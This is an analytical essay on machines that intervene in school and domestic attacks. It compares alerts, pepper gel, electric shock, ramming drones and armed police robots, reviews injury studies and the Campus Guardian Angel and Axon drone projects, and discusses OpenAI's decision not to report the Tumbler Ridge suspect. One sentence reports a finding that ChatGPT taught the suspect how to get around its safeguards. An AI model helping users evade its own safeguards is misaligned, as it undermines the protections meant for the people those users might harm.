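An alert to the police does no physical harm by itself, and a machine can send one while doing something else. It helps most when the attack lasts long enough for someone to arrive, so it could not have stopped the gunman at Antioch, who fired for 17 seconds. Even after police arrive, they may not stop the attack quickly. According to Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), police at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022 took 77 minutes to get close enough to kill a gunman who murdered 19 children and two teachers. A mistaken alert can also send armed officers to someone like Taki Allen. The school should therefore label its alerts as automatic, attach the pictures, and send any cancellation to everyone who received the original.

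A spoken warning does almost no harm and may work on someone who is hesitating or who thought nobody was watching. It will probably fail with an attacker who expects to die, someone in a psychotic episode or someone who can't hear it. If the machine speaks directions aloud to pupils hiding from a gunman, he will hear them too.

The wording of a spoken command also matters. "Move apart" is safer for both people than the more obvious "Drop the knife." If the boy holding the knife has just disarmed his attacker, dropping it would put it back within the attacker's reach. If he backs away when told to move apart, that also gives the operator some evidence that he is not the attacker, although a frightened victim may well hang on.

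According to Dawn, pilots for the school drone company Campus Guardian Angel would try to persuade a pupil who is walking around with a gun to put it down, but would go straight to ramming him with a drone or using pepper gel if he were already shooting. This approach makes sense, though nobody has yet tried it in a real attack.

Cooney and colleagues suggest sirens, lights and even a fearful expression on the robot's face. These could bring adults to help and might distract an attacker long enough for the victim to break free. They also affect everyone else in the corridor. They may distract the victim instead, a siren can drown out the operator's voice, and flashing lights can cause a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. Some Japanese security robots can emit smoke, which would hide a victim from a gunman but would also hide the exit from the victim and both people from the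 camera.

### Doors, obstruction and restraint

Opening a door for the victim seldom hurts anyone, unless it also lets the attacker through. Locking one is much riskier. A locked door can keep an attacker out of a classroom, but it does nothing once he has hold of his victim, and it may shut pupils in with him or keep a teacher out. The designer also has to decide whether the lock opens when the fire alarm sounds. If it does, the attacker can set off the alarm to get in, but if it doesn't, people may be trapped in a fire. A lock that always opens from inside the classroom avoids the worst of these risks, but pupils in the corridor still can't get in.

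The smart home that Cooney and colleagues imagine could remove its stairs and raise barriers to trip an attacker. This is a use of force even though it involves no weapon. A fall can kill, and the victim, who may be running the same way, could fall too.

A robot can also move between the attacker and the victim if there is still room. In a narrow corridor, this might delay a boy with a knife for several seconds, though he may get round the robot or push it over. The robot would give poor cover against a gun. A heavier robot would be harder to push over, but it can crush a foot, pin the victim against a wall or block the victim's only way out.

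Holding the attacker's arms would stop the knife without blinding anybody. The machine would need to be strong enough to control a struggling person and gentle enough not to break his wrist or press on his chest. Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2025), in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*, warn that police restraint techniques can cause asphyxia by restricting breathing or blood flow. Restraint would also be particularly dangerous if the machine mistook the victim for the attacker, because it would hold the victim still while the attacker stabbed him.

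### Injuries from gel and electric shock

Pepper gel causes burning pain and makes it hard to see. It can stop a person who needs to find his victim, but a boy who already has hold of someone can go on stabbing with his eyes shut. An electric-shock weapon fires probes that attach to the body and carry a current through wires. The current makes the muscles contract, so the person loses control and usually falls. The weapon fails if a probe misses or catches in a loose coat, and when two boys are rolling on the floor, a probe may hit the wrong one. Some models can also shock a person when pressed against the body, but this causes pain without the same loss of control.

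Nielsen and colleagues combined 19 studies of real police encounters, mostly in the United States, covering about 118,000 incidents. The table gives the average share of people injured, with larger studies counting for more.

| Force used by police | All studies | Higher-quality studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% |
| Electric-shock weapon | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
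| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |

Pepper spray and electric shock have the lowest rates in both columns, while the order of the others changes. These figures don't support the idea that grabbing or wrestling someone is gentler than spraying him.

The figures are rough. They include bruises as well as serious injuries, police officers recorded most of the injuries, and two studies did not count the puncture wounds that probes leave. Results for pepper spray ranged from 2.3 per cent in one study to 74.5 per cent in another. Officers also choose a weapon to suit the situation, so the table can't show what would have happened if they had sprayed a man instead of hitting him. The table also doesn't measure whether a weapon worked, so one that injured 6 per cent of people and stopped nobody would still compare well.

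*Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 31 studies of tear gas and pepper spray. The studies described 5,131 injured people, two of whom died, neither from pepper spray. About 6 per cent of the injuries from pepper spray were severe, compared with 28 per cent of those from CS, the usual tear gas. These are shares of injuries, not of people sprayed, and Haar and colleagues accept that their data cannot give the risk from any one exposure. About 3,700 of the injured came from the records of a single American poison control system, so they had felt ill or worried enough for someone to seek advice.

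Haar and colleagues' findings about the conditions of exposure are more useful to a school. Injuries tend to be worse in enclosed spaces and where people can't get away, and a spray aimed at the face can damage the surface of the eye. Children are more vulnerable to severe injury from toxic chemicals. Dimitroglou, Rachiotis and Hadjichristodoulou (2015), in *Exposure to the Riot Control Agent CS and Potential Health Effects*, also linked life-threatening cases of CS exposure to confined spaces. A crowded school corridor combines most of these conditions. Irritants can also cause panic. Haar and colleagues mention stampedes that followed their use and killed at least 20 people at an Egyptian stadium in 2015 and 43 people in South Africa in 2001. A school has smaller crowds, but panic on a staircase could still injure people.

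Gel is thicker than spray and should drift less, so these reviews probably overstate its danger to people further away. They contain little about the danger to the two boys on the floor, who would smear the gel over each other. The victim would then be unable to see while next to an attacker who still had a knife.

The laboratory evidence on electric-shock weapons is more reassuring than it should be. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 experimental studies and found no evidence that exposure was associated with adverse health outcomes. But most of the volunteers were healthy and fit, many were police officers, and the manufacturer had at least partly funded 17 studies. The manufacturer's own guidelines describe exposure as safe only for a few seconds, and only for healthy people who are not children, elderly,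 pregnant, intoxicated or mentally ill. That excludes nearly every pupil in a school, and it excludes the boy in a psychotic episode both because he is a child and because he is mentally ill.

Evidence from police work is mixed. Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan (2022), in *The use of TASER devices in UK policing*, judge the weapon relatively safe when officers use it lawfully, but note that it may have contributed to a small number of deaths. Four comparisons in the review by Nielsen and colleagues found between 30 and 78 per cent fewer injuries where police had the weapons. One study, which the reviewers rated as low quality, found that sudden deaths in custody were 6.4 times as common after police forces introduced the weapons. That doesn't establish that the weapons caused the deaths, but it is a good reason not to judge them by minor injuries alone.

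A shock may also make it harder for someone to follow orders. In one randomised trial that Baliatsas and colleagues describe, volunteers did worse at verbal learning and memory for up to an hour after being shocked, though another study found no significant decline in mental performance. A machine that shocks a boy and then orders him to lie down should not treat a slow response as new resistance.

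International standards have long called for this sort of inquiry. The Basic Principles of 1990 say that incapacitating weapons should be carefully evaluated to limit the danger to people who are not involved. The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) sets out general principles on force, then discusses each weapon using particular scenarios, with a focus on public assemblies. An assembly is perhaps the closest police equivalent of a school corridor, since most people within range have done nothing wrong. A deployer needs the same level of detail, because knowing that police may carry pepper spray does little to settle whether a ceiling nozzle should release gel above thirty pupils.

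### Striking and lethal force

A drone that flies into an attacker can spoil his aim or knock him off balance without leaving anything in the air. If it misses, it loses time and may hit the person behind him. Campus Guardian Angel's drones weigh about a kilogram, so the blow itself might do less damage than a fall or a hit in the eye. The baton figures in the table are the nearest comparison, but an officer can aim a baton at someone's leg, and it would be hard for a pilot to aim a drone that precisely while the target is struggling.

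Lethal force can stop a gunman at a distance when nothing less harmful would reach him in time. But a bullet may miss him, or pass through him and hit a pupil. If the machine shoots the wrong person, the harm can't be remedied as it could be after a mistaken use of pepper spray. These risks are another reason to keep lethal weapons off machines in schools.

### A worked comparison of gel and ramming

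The medical reviews don't report how often each weapon stops an attack, so every number in this example is invented. An unstopped attack does 100 units of harm to the victim. Gel stops the attack 70 per cent of the time and does 3 units of harm to its target. Ramming stops it 80 per cent of the time and does 10 units of harm to its target.

If the target is certainly the attacker, ramming spares the victim 10 more units of harm on average and does 7 more units of harm to the attacker. If harm to a real attacker counts at half weight, those 7 units count as 3.5, and ramming is better by 6.5.

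If the target is the wrong person, assume that neither response helps the victim. Harm to a mistaken target counts double, so ramming is worse than gel by 14 units. Let *p* be the probability that the target is the wrong person. Ramming is the better choice when

6.5 × (1 − *p*) > 14 × *p*

which means when *p* is below 6.5 ÷ 20.5, or about 32 per cent.

People will disagree about the weights. For instance, someone who accepts McMahan's account of liability would give full weight to harm suffered by the boy in a psychotic episode.

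| Weight of harm to a real attacker | Weight of harm to a mistaken target | Ramming beats gel if the chance of a mistaken target is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 16% |
| 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 | 5 | 8% |

The result is just as sensitive to facts that nobody in the school is likely to know. With the original weights, if ramming stops 75 per cent of attacks instead of 80, the limit falls from 32 per cent to about 10. If it stops fewer than 73.5 per cent, it is never the better choice. If the gel also does 3 units of harm to each bystander, and this harm counts double, the limit rises to 61 per cent with one bystander and 90 per cent with two. So the gel may be less harmful than ramming in an empty corridor but more harmful between lessons, when bystanders are nearby.

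By the same calculation, using gel is better than doing nothing as long as the chance of a mistaken target is below 92 per cent. That would allow spraying a boy who is nine times as likely to be innocent as guilty, which hardly anyone would accept.

Part of the problem is the assumption that an error merely fails to help. If the target is a boy who has just disarmed his attacker, he may have been safe until the machine intervened. Suppose that whenever the gel or the drone incapacitates him, the other boy takes the knife and stabs him. The limit for using gel then drops to 47 per cent, and the limit for preferring ramming to gel drops to 21 per cent. Ramming's higher success rate partly counts against it, because ramming incapacitates a defender as reliably as an attacker.

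Even 47 per cent seems too high. Under this calculation, a large enough benefit always outweighs an innocent person's right not to be sprayed, even if that right is given twice the weight. A school could reasonably set a fixed limit on the chance of error, whatever the calculation allows. The averages also obscure the far greater harm to some people, such as a pupil with severe asthma.

The example also treats the responses as alternatives, though a machine could try them in turn. Suppose a shout stops 20 per cent of attacks and harms nobody. Shouting first and spraying only if that fails protects the victim as well as spraying at once, provided the delay doesn't reduce the gel's success rate below 62.5 per cent. A fifth of the attackers would not be sprayed. The operator might also use the extra seconds to notice that she had the wrong boy before he was sprayed.

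### Systems that can only report

Many systems that could detect signs of an attack cannot stop it themselves. A smart speaker may pick up screams, or a chatbot may receive a message from someone planning to hurt a classmate. The only decision for such a system is whom to tell and when.

If an attack is under way, the victim may be killed while the machine waits for a person to check. Suppose a smart speaker in a flat picks up a woman screaming that her husband has a knife. There is a good case for it to call the emergency services immediately, as a fire alarm might, so long as the dispatcher knows that no person has confirmed the attack. The alert should be silent, because announcing it could provoke the husband. The speaker might have picked up a film, but a dispatcher can listen or ring back to check.

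A threat of later violence allows more time, so a person should read the conversation before anyone contacts the police. There are strong grounds for a report when a user names a victim or a place, has a weapon or is trying to get one, and seems serious. A novelist describing a shooting doesn't give such grounds, nor does someone who is frightened by his own violent thoughts and asks for help, unless he adds details that suggest a plan. An AI assistant can roughly sort these cases and pass the worrying ones to its company's staff, but it usually knows only what the user has typed, so it is poorly placed to settle the doubtful ones alone.

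### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured at least 25. Police identified the suspect as an 18-year-old who had apparently shot herself. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relies on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, she had described scenes of gun violence to OpenAI's ChatGPT over several days the previous June. Automated systems flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees examined them. Some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but contacted the police only after the shooting.

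OpenAI said that the case had not met its standard for a report, which was "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". That standard resembles the law's test for using force, and it seems too strict for a call to the police. It makes sense to require imminence before spraying or shooting someone, because force used too early may injure a person who would never have attacked. A report can come earlier because it gives the police time to investigate. In June the attack was about eight months away, so employees could have applied the imminence condition correctly and still not reported the case.

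The company has since moved in this direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* describes a letter to Canada's AI minister in which OpenAI promised more flexible criteria for sharing data, direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of users who evade its controls. An OpenAI vice-president said the company would have reported the account under the new rules. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is easy to write a rule that catches a case one already knows about. A proper test would also count how many harmless people the company would report to the police under the new rules.

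That number could be large, since most alarms would probably be false, as they are with gun detectors. OpenAI cited the distress that needless police contact can cause as one reason for caution, and the officers may arrive armed. Someone could also type threats into another person's account to get that person into trouble. Still, a false report does less damage than a mistaken use of force if the police treat it as a reason to ask questions, but it becomes much more dangerous if they treat it as confirmation that the person is armed.

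The privacy objection concerns everyone who uses a chatbot. People tell these systems things they have told nobody else, and some of them are trying not to act on violent thoughts. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop talking, and the company would lose the warning and the chance to direct them to help. A company can reduce this risk by publishing its threshold, letting only a few trained people read flagged conversations, and passing on only what the police need. It can't eliminate the risk, because a reporting rule works only if some conversations don't stay private.

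It is hard to know whether a report from OpenAI to the police would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to Financial Express, police had already visited the suspect's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. They might have filed OpenAI's report without acting on it. But that history also made a report more valuable, because officers who knew about the guns could have judged her chatbot conversations better than anyone at the company. OpenAI's ban gave the police no information and did not guarantee that she would stop using chatbots.

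Several lawsuits concern how OpenAI decided not to alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that the company's global affairs team, under a veteran political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert them. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province filed its suit in California and alleges that the promised reforms never came, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

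Whatever the courts decide about those claims, the staff who judge a threat should not answer to the people who manage the company's reputation. They also need to know how the chatbot responded. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the suspect how to get around its safeguards. If that is right, reviewers who saw only her side of the conversation would have missed an important part of the danger.

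## Armed robots and drones in policing and schools, and who gives the order

In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas, Texas, shot dead five police officers and wounded several others. Police cornered him in a college building, and hours of negotiation failed. Officers then fixed a pound of plastic explosive to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him and set off the charge. *Policing Police Robots* calls this the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. It was still the only such use when the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, proposed rules for police robots.

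The police chief, David Brown, gave the order, and the robot could not make decisions itself. Brown had more time than an operator watching a stabbing, and more time usually means more options. A man who has just shot so many people and still has a rifle may shoot again at any moment. But the robot could approach him without endangering an officer, and it didn't have to carry a bomb. In the same year, according to Isaacs and colleagues, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. The hostage-taker may have been easier to approach, so the comparison doesn't prove Brown wrong. Still, Brown's officers were improvising with a machine not designed to hurt people, and a department that had planned for such a siege might have had something less deadly to send in.

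### San Francisco and the question of who may authorise

Police in Oakland and San Francisco later sought advance approval to use lethal robots. California requires police forces to get their local elected body's approval for a policy on military-style equipment, which includes robots. Oakland's police dropped their request in October 2022, but San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a similar one on 29 November. Police could have used a robot to kill when lives were at imminent risk and other methods had failed or would not work, and only a few senior officers could have given the order. After a public backlash, the board reversed its decision a week later.

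Reserving the order for senior officers makes sense in a siege like the one in Dallas, but it wouldn't work in a shooting like the one at Antioch High School, because nobody could brief a deputy chief within 17 seconds. The rule would therefore have limited lethal robots to slow cases, where police have the best chance of ending the danger another way.

EFF, a digital-rights organisation, says San Francisco was the first city to change its policy to ban police from using deadly force through robots. It considers the ban too narrow and wants cities to include drones and also prohibit pepper spray, electric shock and ramming. This broader ban would stop a police robot from using pepper gel on the boy with the knife in the school corridor, even though the gel might do much less harm than an officer's pistol.

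### Axon's electric-shock drone

Axon, which makes the Taser electric-shock weapon, asked its AI Ethics Board, a group of outside advisers, about putting one on a drone or robot for police. According to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*, the board voted 8 to 4 in May 2022 against even a pilot programme. Later that month a gunman murdered 21 people at a school in Uvalde. About a week afterwards, Axon announced it would develop the drone for schools and other places where mass shootings might happen, a use the board had never evaluated.

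Nine board members resigned. The Policing Project says the board had 12 members, whereas Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives 13. The company paused the project within days.

In the announcement, Axon promised that a human operator would make every decision to use force and would agree in advance to take legal and moral responsibility for it. Software would help the operator aim. Operators who were not in immediate danger would have to calm the situation where possible and use the least force necessary. Police agencies would publish the circumstances in which they would send a drone, and a committee would review recordings of every use.

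The board had worked out its own safeguards. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* lists a permanent ban on releasing a drone with an autonomous weapon, a duty to attempt de-escalation, and a requirement that police first get authorisation from a legislature. Both sides therefore agreed that a person should decide whether to fire, but they disagreed about whether the drone should exist and whether a company could start on it without public approval. The members who left said in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* that the drone had no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem, and that the surveillance it needed would harm communities that police already watch too closely.

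Axon's advisers could not stop the project by voting against it. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told The Markup (*Axon's ethics board resigned over taser-armed drones*, 2023) that he had begged the chief executive not to go public without consulting the board. Publicity and the resignations seem to have stopped the project, but only for a while. Isaacs and colleagues report that Axon has kept the idea open and has bought a company whose drones can carry a noise device that fires a burst of five 165-decibel shots (a handgun produces about 140 decibels).

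### The Campus Guardian Angel drones

Another company has since brought remotely operated drones that can use force into schools. Pilots fly Mithril Defense's Campus Guardian Angel drones from a control room in Austin, Texas, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026). The company says that people, not artificial intelligence, fly the drones.

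A response begins when a teacher or other staff member presses a panic button or uses the company's phone app. A team of 11 in Austin then takes over. Four members fly drones, one tracks the attacker, one selects the most useful camera views, and four talk to police, teachers and the people who reported the threat. According to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, a tactical commander directs them all and is usually someone who has rescued hostages with special forces or a police SWAT team. The team works from a three-dimensional digital model of the school, overlaid with live pictures from the building's cameras.

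The drones are kept in armoured boxes in the corridors. They carry sirens, strobe lights, two-way radios and pepper gel, and they can ram an attacker. Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* also lists flash-bang devices and lances for breaking windows. Published accounts differ about the irritant. According to Geo.tv's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), the drones fire no projectiles, but Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026) mentions pepper balls, and The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026) mentions powdered bullets. A school should find out which it is buying, because a ball can damage an eye when it hits, and powder is likely to drift further than gel.

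The company aims to launch a drone within five seconds of the alarm, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. Government Technology reports that the drones fly at 30 to 50 miles per hour indoors and 100 outdoors, while *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) gives a top speed of 60.

Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, told Government Technology that the first school demonstration, in which three special forces soldiers played the attackers, had proved the idea. This was a harder test than knocking over a dummy, but the company ran it. Central Florida Public Media's *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school shootings* (2026) reports Marston's claim that every officer who has seen a live demonstration would want the drones. Their enthusiasm is little evidence of how often a pilot would pick the wrong person in a crowd. A reader quoted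 in Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?* complained that the test videos never show corridors full of panicking children.

Nobody had used the drones in a real shooting by mid-October 2026, Roebuck reports, and no account of a later use has appeared.

### Which schools have them, and what they cost

In May 2026, eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned to join state-funded pilots. Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 pupils, was to be the first, with 39 drones. John Adams Academy, a new school in Colorado, later joined them. The company has given many demonstrations in Texas, but The Texas Tribune corrected its report to make clear that one district had not committed to the system and another was not seeking money to install it.

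Installing drones takes less time than getting the service running. The Texas Tribune reported that the service should be running at three Florida schools by the end of March. By August, thousands of Florida pupils were returning to schools with drones, according to *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026). Yet Roebuck reported in mid-October that the service was still not running at the schools. A parent could easily think that the boxes on the corridor wall already offered some protection.

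The company's spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the service costs about $8 per pupil per month, twice the price Government Technology reported earlier. For a school of Deltona's size, that comes to about $163,000 a year. Blad reports a price of roughly 50 cents per square foot per year, or half that if the school buys the equipment. Florida and Georgia have each set aside about $550,000 for the pilots, so the schools do not have to pay.

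Critics ask what else the money could buy. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, told Straight Arrow that the lawsuits he sees after shootings mostly allege human failures, such as poor training and communication, and that people still prop doors open. Marston compares the drones to fire sprinklers, which schools install in addition to holding fire drills. The comparison is fair on cost and readiness. But using a drone requires identifying the attacker, and a mistake could injure the wrong person, whereas a sprinkler that goes off by mistake only gets everyone wet.

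### Who decides to spray or ram

The teacher who presses the button starts the response but does not order any force. According to The Colorado Sun, the command centre decides second by second whether to launch, sound the alarms, release gel or ram the attacker, while talking to the school and the police. Roebuck reports that the company will ask police for permission to use force but won't wait for it in an emergency.

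The law of defence of others seems to allow this. A caretaker who sees a stabbing does not need police permission to pull the attacker away, and a private pilot in Austin is probably in a similar position. Asking the police is still useful, because they may know that the man with the gun is a detective, or may be about to come in themselves. It would be sensible to treat a refusal as binding and silence as permission. If a refusal were not binding, the company would be free to spray a man whom an officer at the scene had just identified as a colleague.

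School staff can raise an alarm and answer questions, but a pilot in another state chooses the target. If the school wants limits on that choice, it has to put them in the contract. For instance, it could forbid ramming on staircases, or require the pilot to try speaking first when nobody has fired. The contract should also specify whether the service covers a fight over a knife, since the company designed it for shootings.

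### The argument from speed

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that human approval takes too long. *Policing Police Robots* describes the military argument that a robot may have a fraction of a second to respond to an attack, and allowing for a human veto could use up that time. One Police1 reader similarly preferred AI-controlled drones for schools because they could react faster and more precisely than remote pilots.

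The argument treats the whole response as one delay, though it has several parts, and automation can shorten only some of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | Could automation shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the attack and raises the alarm | Yes, if a sensor notices first, but a camera can't see a hidden gun |
| Launch | The team answers and a drone leaves its box | Yes, by up to about five seconds |
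| Travel | The drone flies to the attacker | Very little |
| Decision | Someone identifies the attacker and chooses a response | Yes, by removing the human check |
| Effect | The gel or the impact stops him | No |

At 50 miles per hour, a drone covers about 220 metres in the ten seconds between the company's launch and arrival targets. That would take it across most schools if the route were straight and every door open. Blad reports that the drones can't get through closed doors, so somebody has to open them, however good the flight software is.

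The shooting at Antioch lasted 17 seconds. If a pupil had pressed a button three seconds after the first shot, a drone that met the company's targets would have arrived 18 seconds after that shot, one second after the shooting ended. If a microphone had detected the first shot at once and the drone had left immediately, it could have arrived after ten seconds, with seven seconds of the attack left.

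Those eight seconds might save a life, but all of them come from a faster alarm and launch, neither of which requires a machine to decide whether to use force. The drone could take off automatically, and a pilot could take over in flight and use its camera to decide on arrival. A false alarm would then send a noisy drone down a corridor, which risks a collision but is much less serious than spraying someone. Centrum.cz's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?* (2026) describes an indoor drone from Brecourt Solutions that already works roughly like this. Its maker claims the launch can begin 0.2 seconds after a detection, but a human operator still does most of the flying.

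Autonomous force could save only the time the pilot needs to decide once the drone has arrived. If she has been watching the cameras during the flight, she may need a second or two when a gunman is standing alone in a corridor and firing. She will need longer when two boys are struggling over a knife, because the images are hard to interpret. Software could decide sooner, but it would be working from the same images. Autonomy therefore saves the most time in the cases where the human check is most useful.

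This argument depends on a trained pilot always being available. If nobody in Austin answers, the alternative to an autonomous drone is no drone at all, so autonomy saves much more than a second. That is the best version of the speed argument, though a second control room would solve much of the problem.

### What the delays in Uvalde show

The attack in Uvalde lasted much longer than the one at Antioch, and people often cite it as the reason for school drones. On 24 May 2022, the gunman crashed a truck near Robb Elementary School at about 11:28 a.m. People nearby saw that he had a gun, and one of them called 911. He entered the building at about 11:33, and the first officers followed about three minutes later. A committee of the Texas House of Representatives concluded that by then he had almost certainly fired more than 100 of the roughly 142 rounds he fired inside.

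Officers approached the two connected classrooms where he was, came under fire and fell back. They treated him as a barricaded suspect and waited for more equipment, officers and keys, even though children in the rooms were calling for help. A team went in and killed him at 12:50, 77 minutes after he entered.

A remotely operated drone might have made the most difference in the five minutes before he went inside. Witnesses had already detected the threat, but the school had nothing that could reach him quickly. It would have needed a drone that could get outdoors and an alarm that staff received. Drones can save time this way without making any decisions. Police in Chula Vista, California, send remotely operated drones to emergency calls. For the most serious calls there, Isaacs and colleagues report an average response time of 3.9 minutes for drones and 6.3 minutes for ground units.

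During the first three minutes inside, a drone would have had to reach the gunman in a classroom. A critic quoted by The Washington Times (2025) objected that drones can't get through locked doors, and said that doors were locked in Uvalde. The Texas committee thought the door to one of the rooms was probably unlocked, but a drone couldn't have turned the handle anyway. It might have broken a window instead, if the glass had no protective film.

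During the remaining 74 minutes, armed officers were in the corridor, but the people in charge did not send them in. Slow reactions and long distances did not cause this delay. A machine that needed no order would not have waited, which is some support for autonomy. But a pilot with standing permission to act would not have had to wait either, and the officers would not have had to if their commanders had followed the usual American training for school shootings, which is to confront the gunman at once. The failure in Uvalde is better evidence for settling in advance who may act than for taking people out of the decision.

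### What a remote operator can't see

Remote control removes the danger to the operator, which may help her judgement. Isaacs and colleagues report the argument that officers who are not afraid for themselves can hold their fire in ambiguous situations and choose less-lethal weapons more often. In one Chula Vista case, a caller had reported a man waving a gun. The drone operator saw that it was a lighter and told the officers on their way. (Whether remote weapons make the use of force more frequent overall is a separate dispute.)

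The drone's operator also loses information. A camera on a fast-moving drone shows a narrow part of the scene, and one Police1 reader compared it to looking through a straw. The operator may not notice a teacher coming up behind the attacker or hear which boy is shouting. EFF doubts that the drones can see who is there, and adds that an attacker may shoot at the drone and hit people fleeing behind it. National School Safety and Security Services' *Weaponized school drones* asks how the operator would tell the gunman from an armed school officer or a staff member trying to stop him.

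The company has partial answers. Its team can use the school's cameras as well as the drone's, and its liaisons can ask the officer what he is wearing. In some respects the team would know more than a caretaker who has just run into the corridor. Marston also relies on his commanders' experience in hostage rescue, which is probably valuable. He says they can tell who the suspect is and when the suspect is about to shoot, but nobody has published how often they are right when an innocent person is holding the gun.

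Delay matters more for a moving drone than for a fixed nozzle. Suppose the picture takes a tenth of a second to reach Austin and the pilot's command takes another tenth to return. At 50 miles per hour, the drone travels about 4.5 metres in that time. If the boy it is aimed at steps sideways, it may hit the person behind him. Flying more slowly near the target reduces the problem but makes the drone easier to hit.

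The connection may also fail because of a power cut, an overloaded network or someone interfering with it, so the drone's designers have to choose what it does next. If it continues towards the last target, it becomes autonomous when nobody can correct it. Having it slow down, land clear of any exit and sound a siren would be safer, but the victim would lose its help, so the school needs another plan for that case. It would be worse if an intruder took control of the drone. Marston told Straight Arrow that this would be "catastrophic" and that the company uses several layers of security in case one fails.

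### When approval becomes a formality

Sharkey's worry about operators who accept a machine's first suggestion applies even more when they can't tell how the machine reached it. *Policing Police Robots* points out that having a human in the loop may mean little if the person in charge can't understand the software's reasoning. An operator who sees only "attacker, 93 per cent" can agree or disagree, but has no evidence to check. She needs to see the pictures behind the score, preferably including the moment when the knife appeared.

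Something similar can happen without artificial intelligence. In the Austin control room, one person tracks the threat and a commander directs the pilots to it. A pilot who releases the gel may be relying entirely on the tracker, who may be relying on a teacher's description of a boy in a red jacket. Eleven people appear to have agreed, although only one witness identified anyone. Isaacs and colleagues warn that when several people share a decision at a distance, each may feel less responsible for it. They also acknowledge that a group in a calm room may judge better than one frightened officer, and they call for more research.

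A control room could reduce the risk by requiring one named supervisor to identify the target from the pictures before anyone uses force. The company could test whether she does this by setting the tracker to mark the wrong person in some drills. If she approves the force anyway, her approval adds no protection, however experienced she is. The drills would also show whether she needs two seconds or ten to identify the target.

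Staffing limits create another risk. Bill King, the company's co-founder, told Government Technology that four teams should be enough for Texas because he could find no sign that the state had ever come close to four attacks at once. But staffing should be based on the number of simultaneous alarms, since each one occupies a team until somebody has checked it, and most will probably be false. A wave of hoax calls could occupy all four teams in a morning. The company would then be tempted to give each team several schools to watch, or to let software handle the first few seconds.

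### Rules on arming robots and drones

No single American law covers all these machines. The main federal provision is section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which forbids anyone to operate a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The Act uses the criminal-law definition of a dangerous weapon, which is something used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury.

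A drone with a pistol clearly falls under section 363's ban. Pepper gel is harder to classify. It can cause serious injury but seldom does, so a company could argue that it isn't "readily capable" of doing so. The drone itself might count as a weapon if its operator means to ram someone with it at 60 miles per hour. The FAA generally doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, so section 363 may not apply in a school corridor, though it could if the pilot followed an attacker out into the car park. Section 363 covers only aircraft, so it would not have affected the robot in Dallas.

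State laws on armed drones vary. North Dakota's 2015 law on police drones began as a proposal to ban all weapons on them, but after lobbying on behalf of the police, the legislature banned only lethal weapons, which still allowed pepper spray and electric shock. Wisconsin goes further and makes it a felony for anyone outside the armed forces to operate a weaponised drone. EFF argues that in many places, whether police arm their drones depends more on the manufacturers' ethical commitments than on any law.

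Those commitments can change. The chief executive of the drone maker Skydio said on a podcast that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The pledge didn't bind other companies, such as Ghost Robotics, which has demonstrated a robot with a firearm, and the signatories did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. The pledge also conflicts with Cooney and colleagues' preference for ordinary robots that can defend someone when necessary. A signatory's care robot could presumably still stand in an attacker's way, but it could not carry the gel.

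The European Union's AI Act has no specific rule on arming police robots. It bans certain uses of AI and requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include some police tools. Whether software that picks out an attacker counts as high-risk would depend on how it works and what product it is part of. A drone flown entirely by hand might fall outside the Act. EU aviation safety rules generally leave police flights to the member states, so national police law and the European Convention on Human Rights would matter more.

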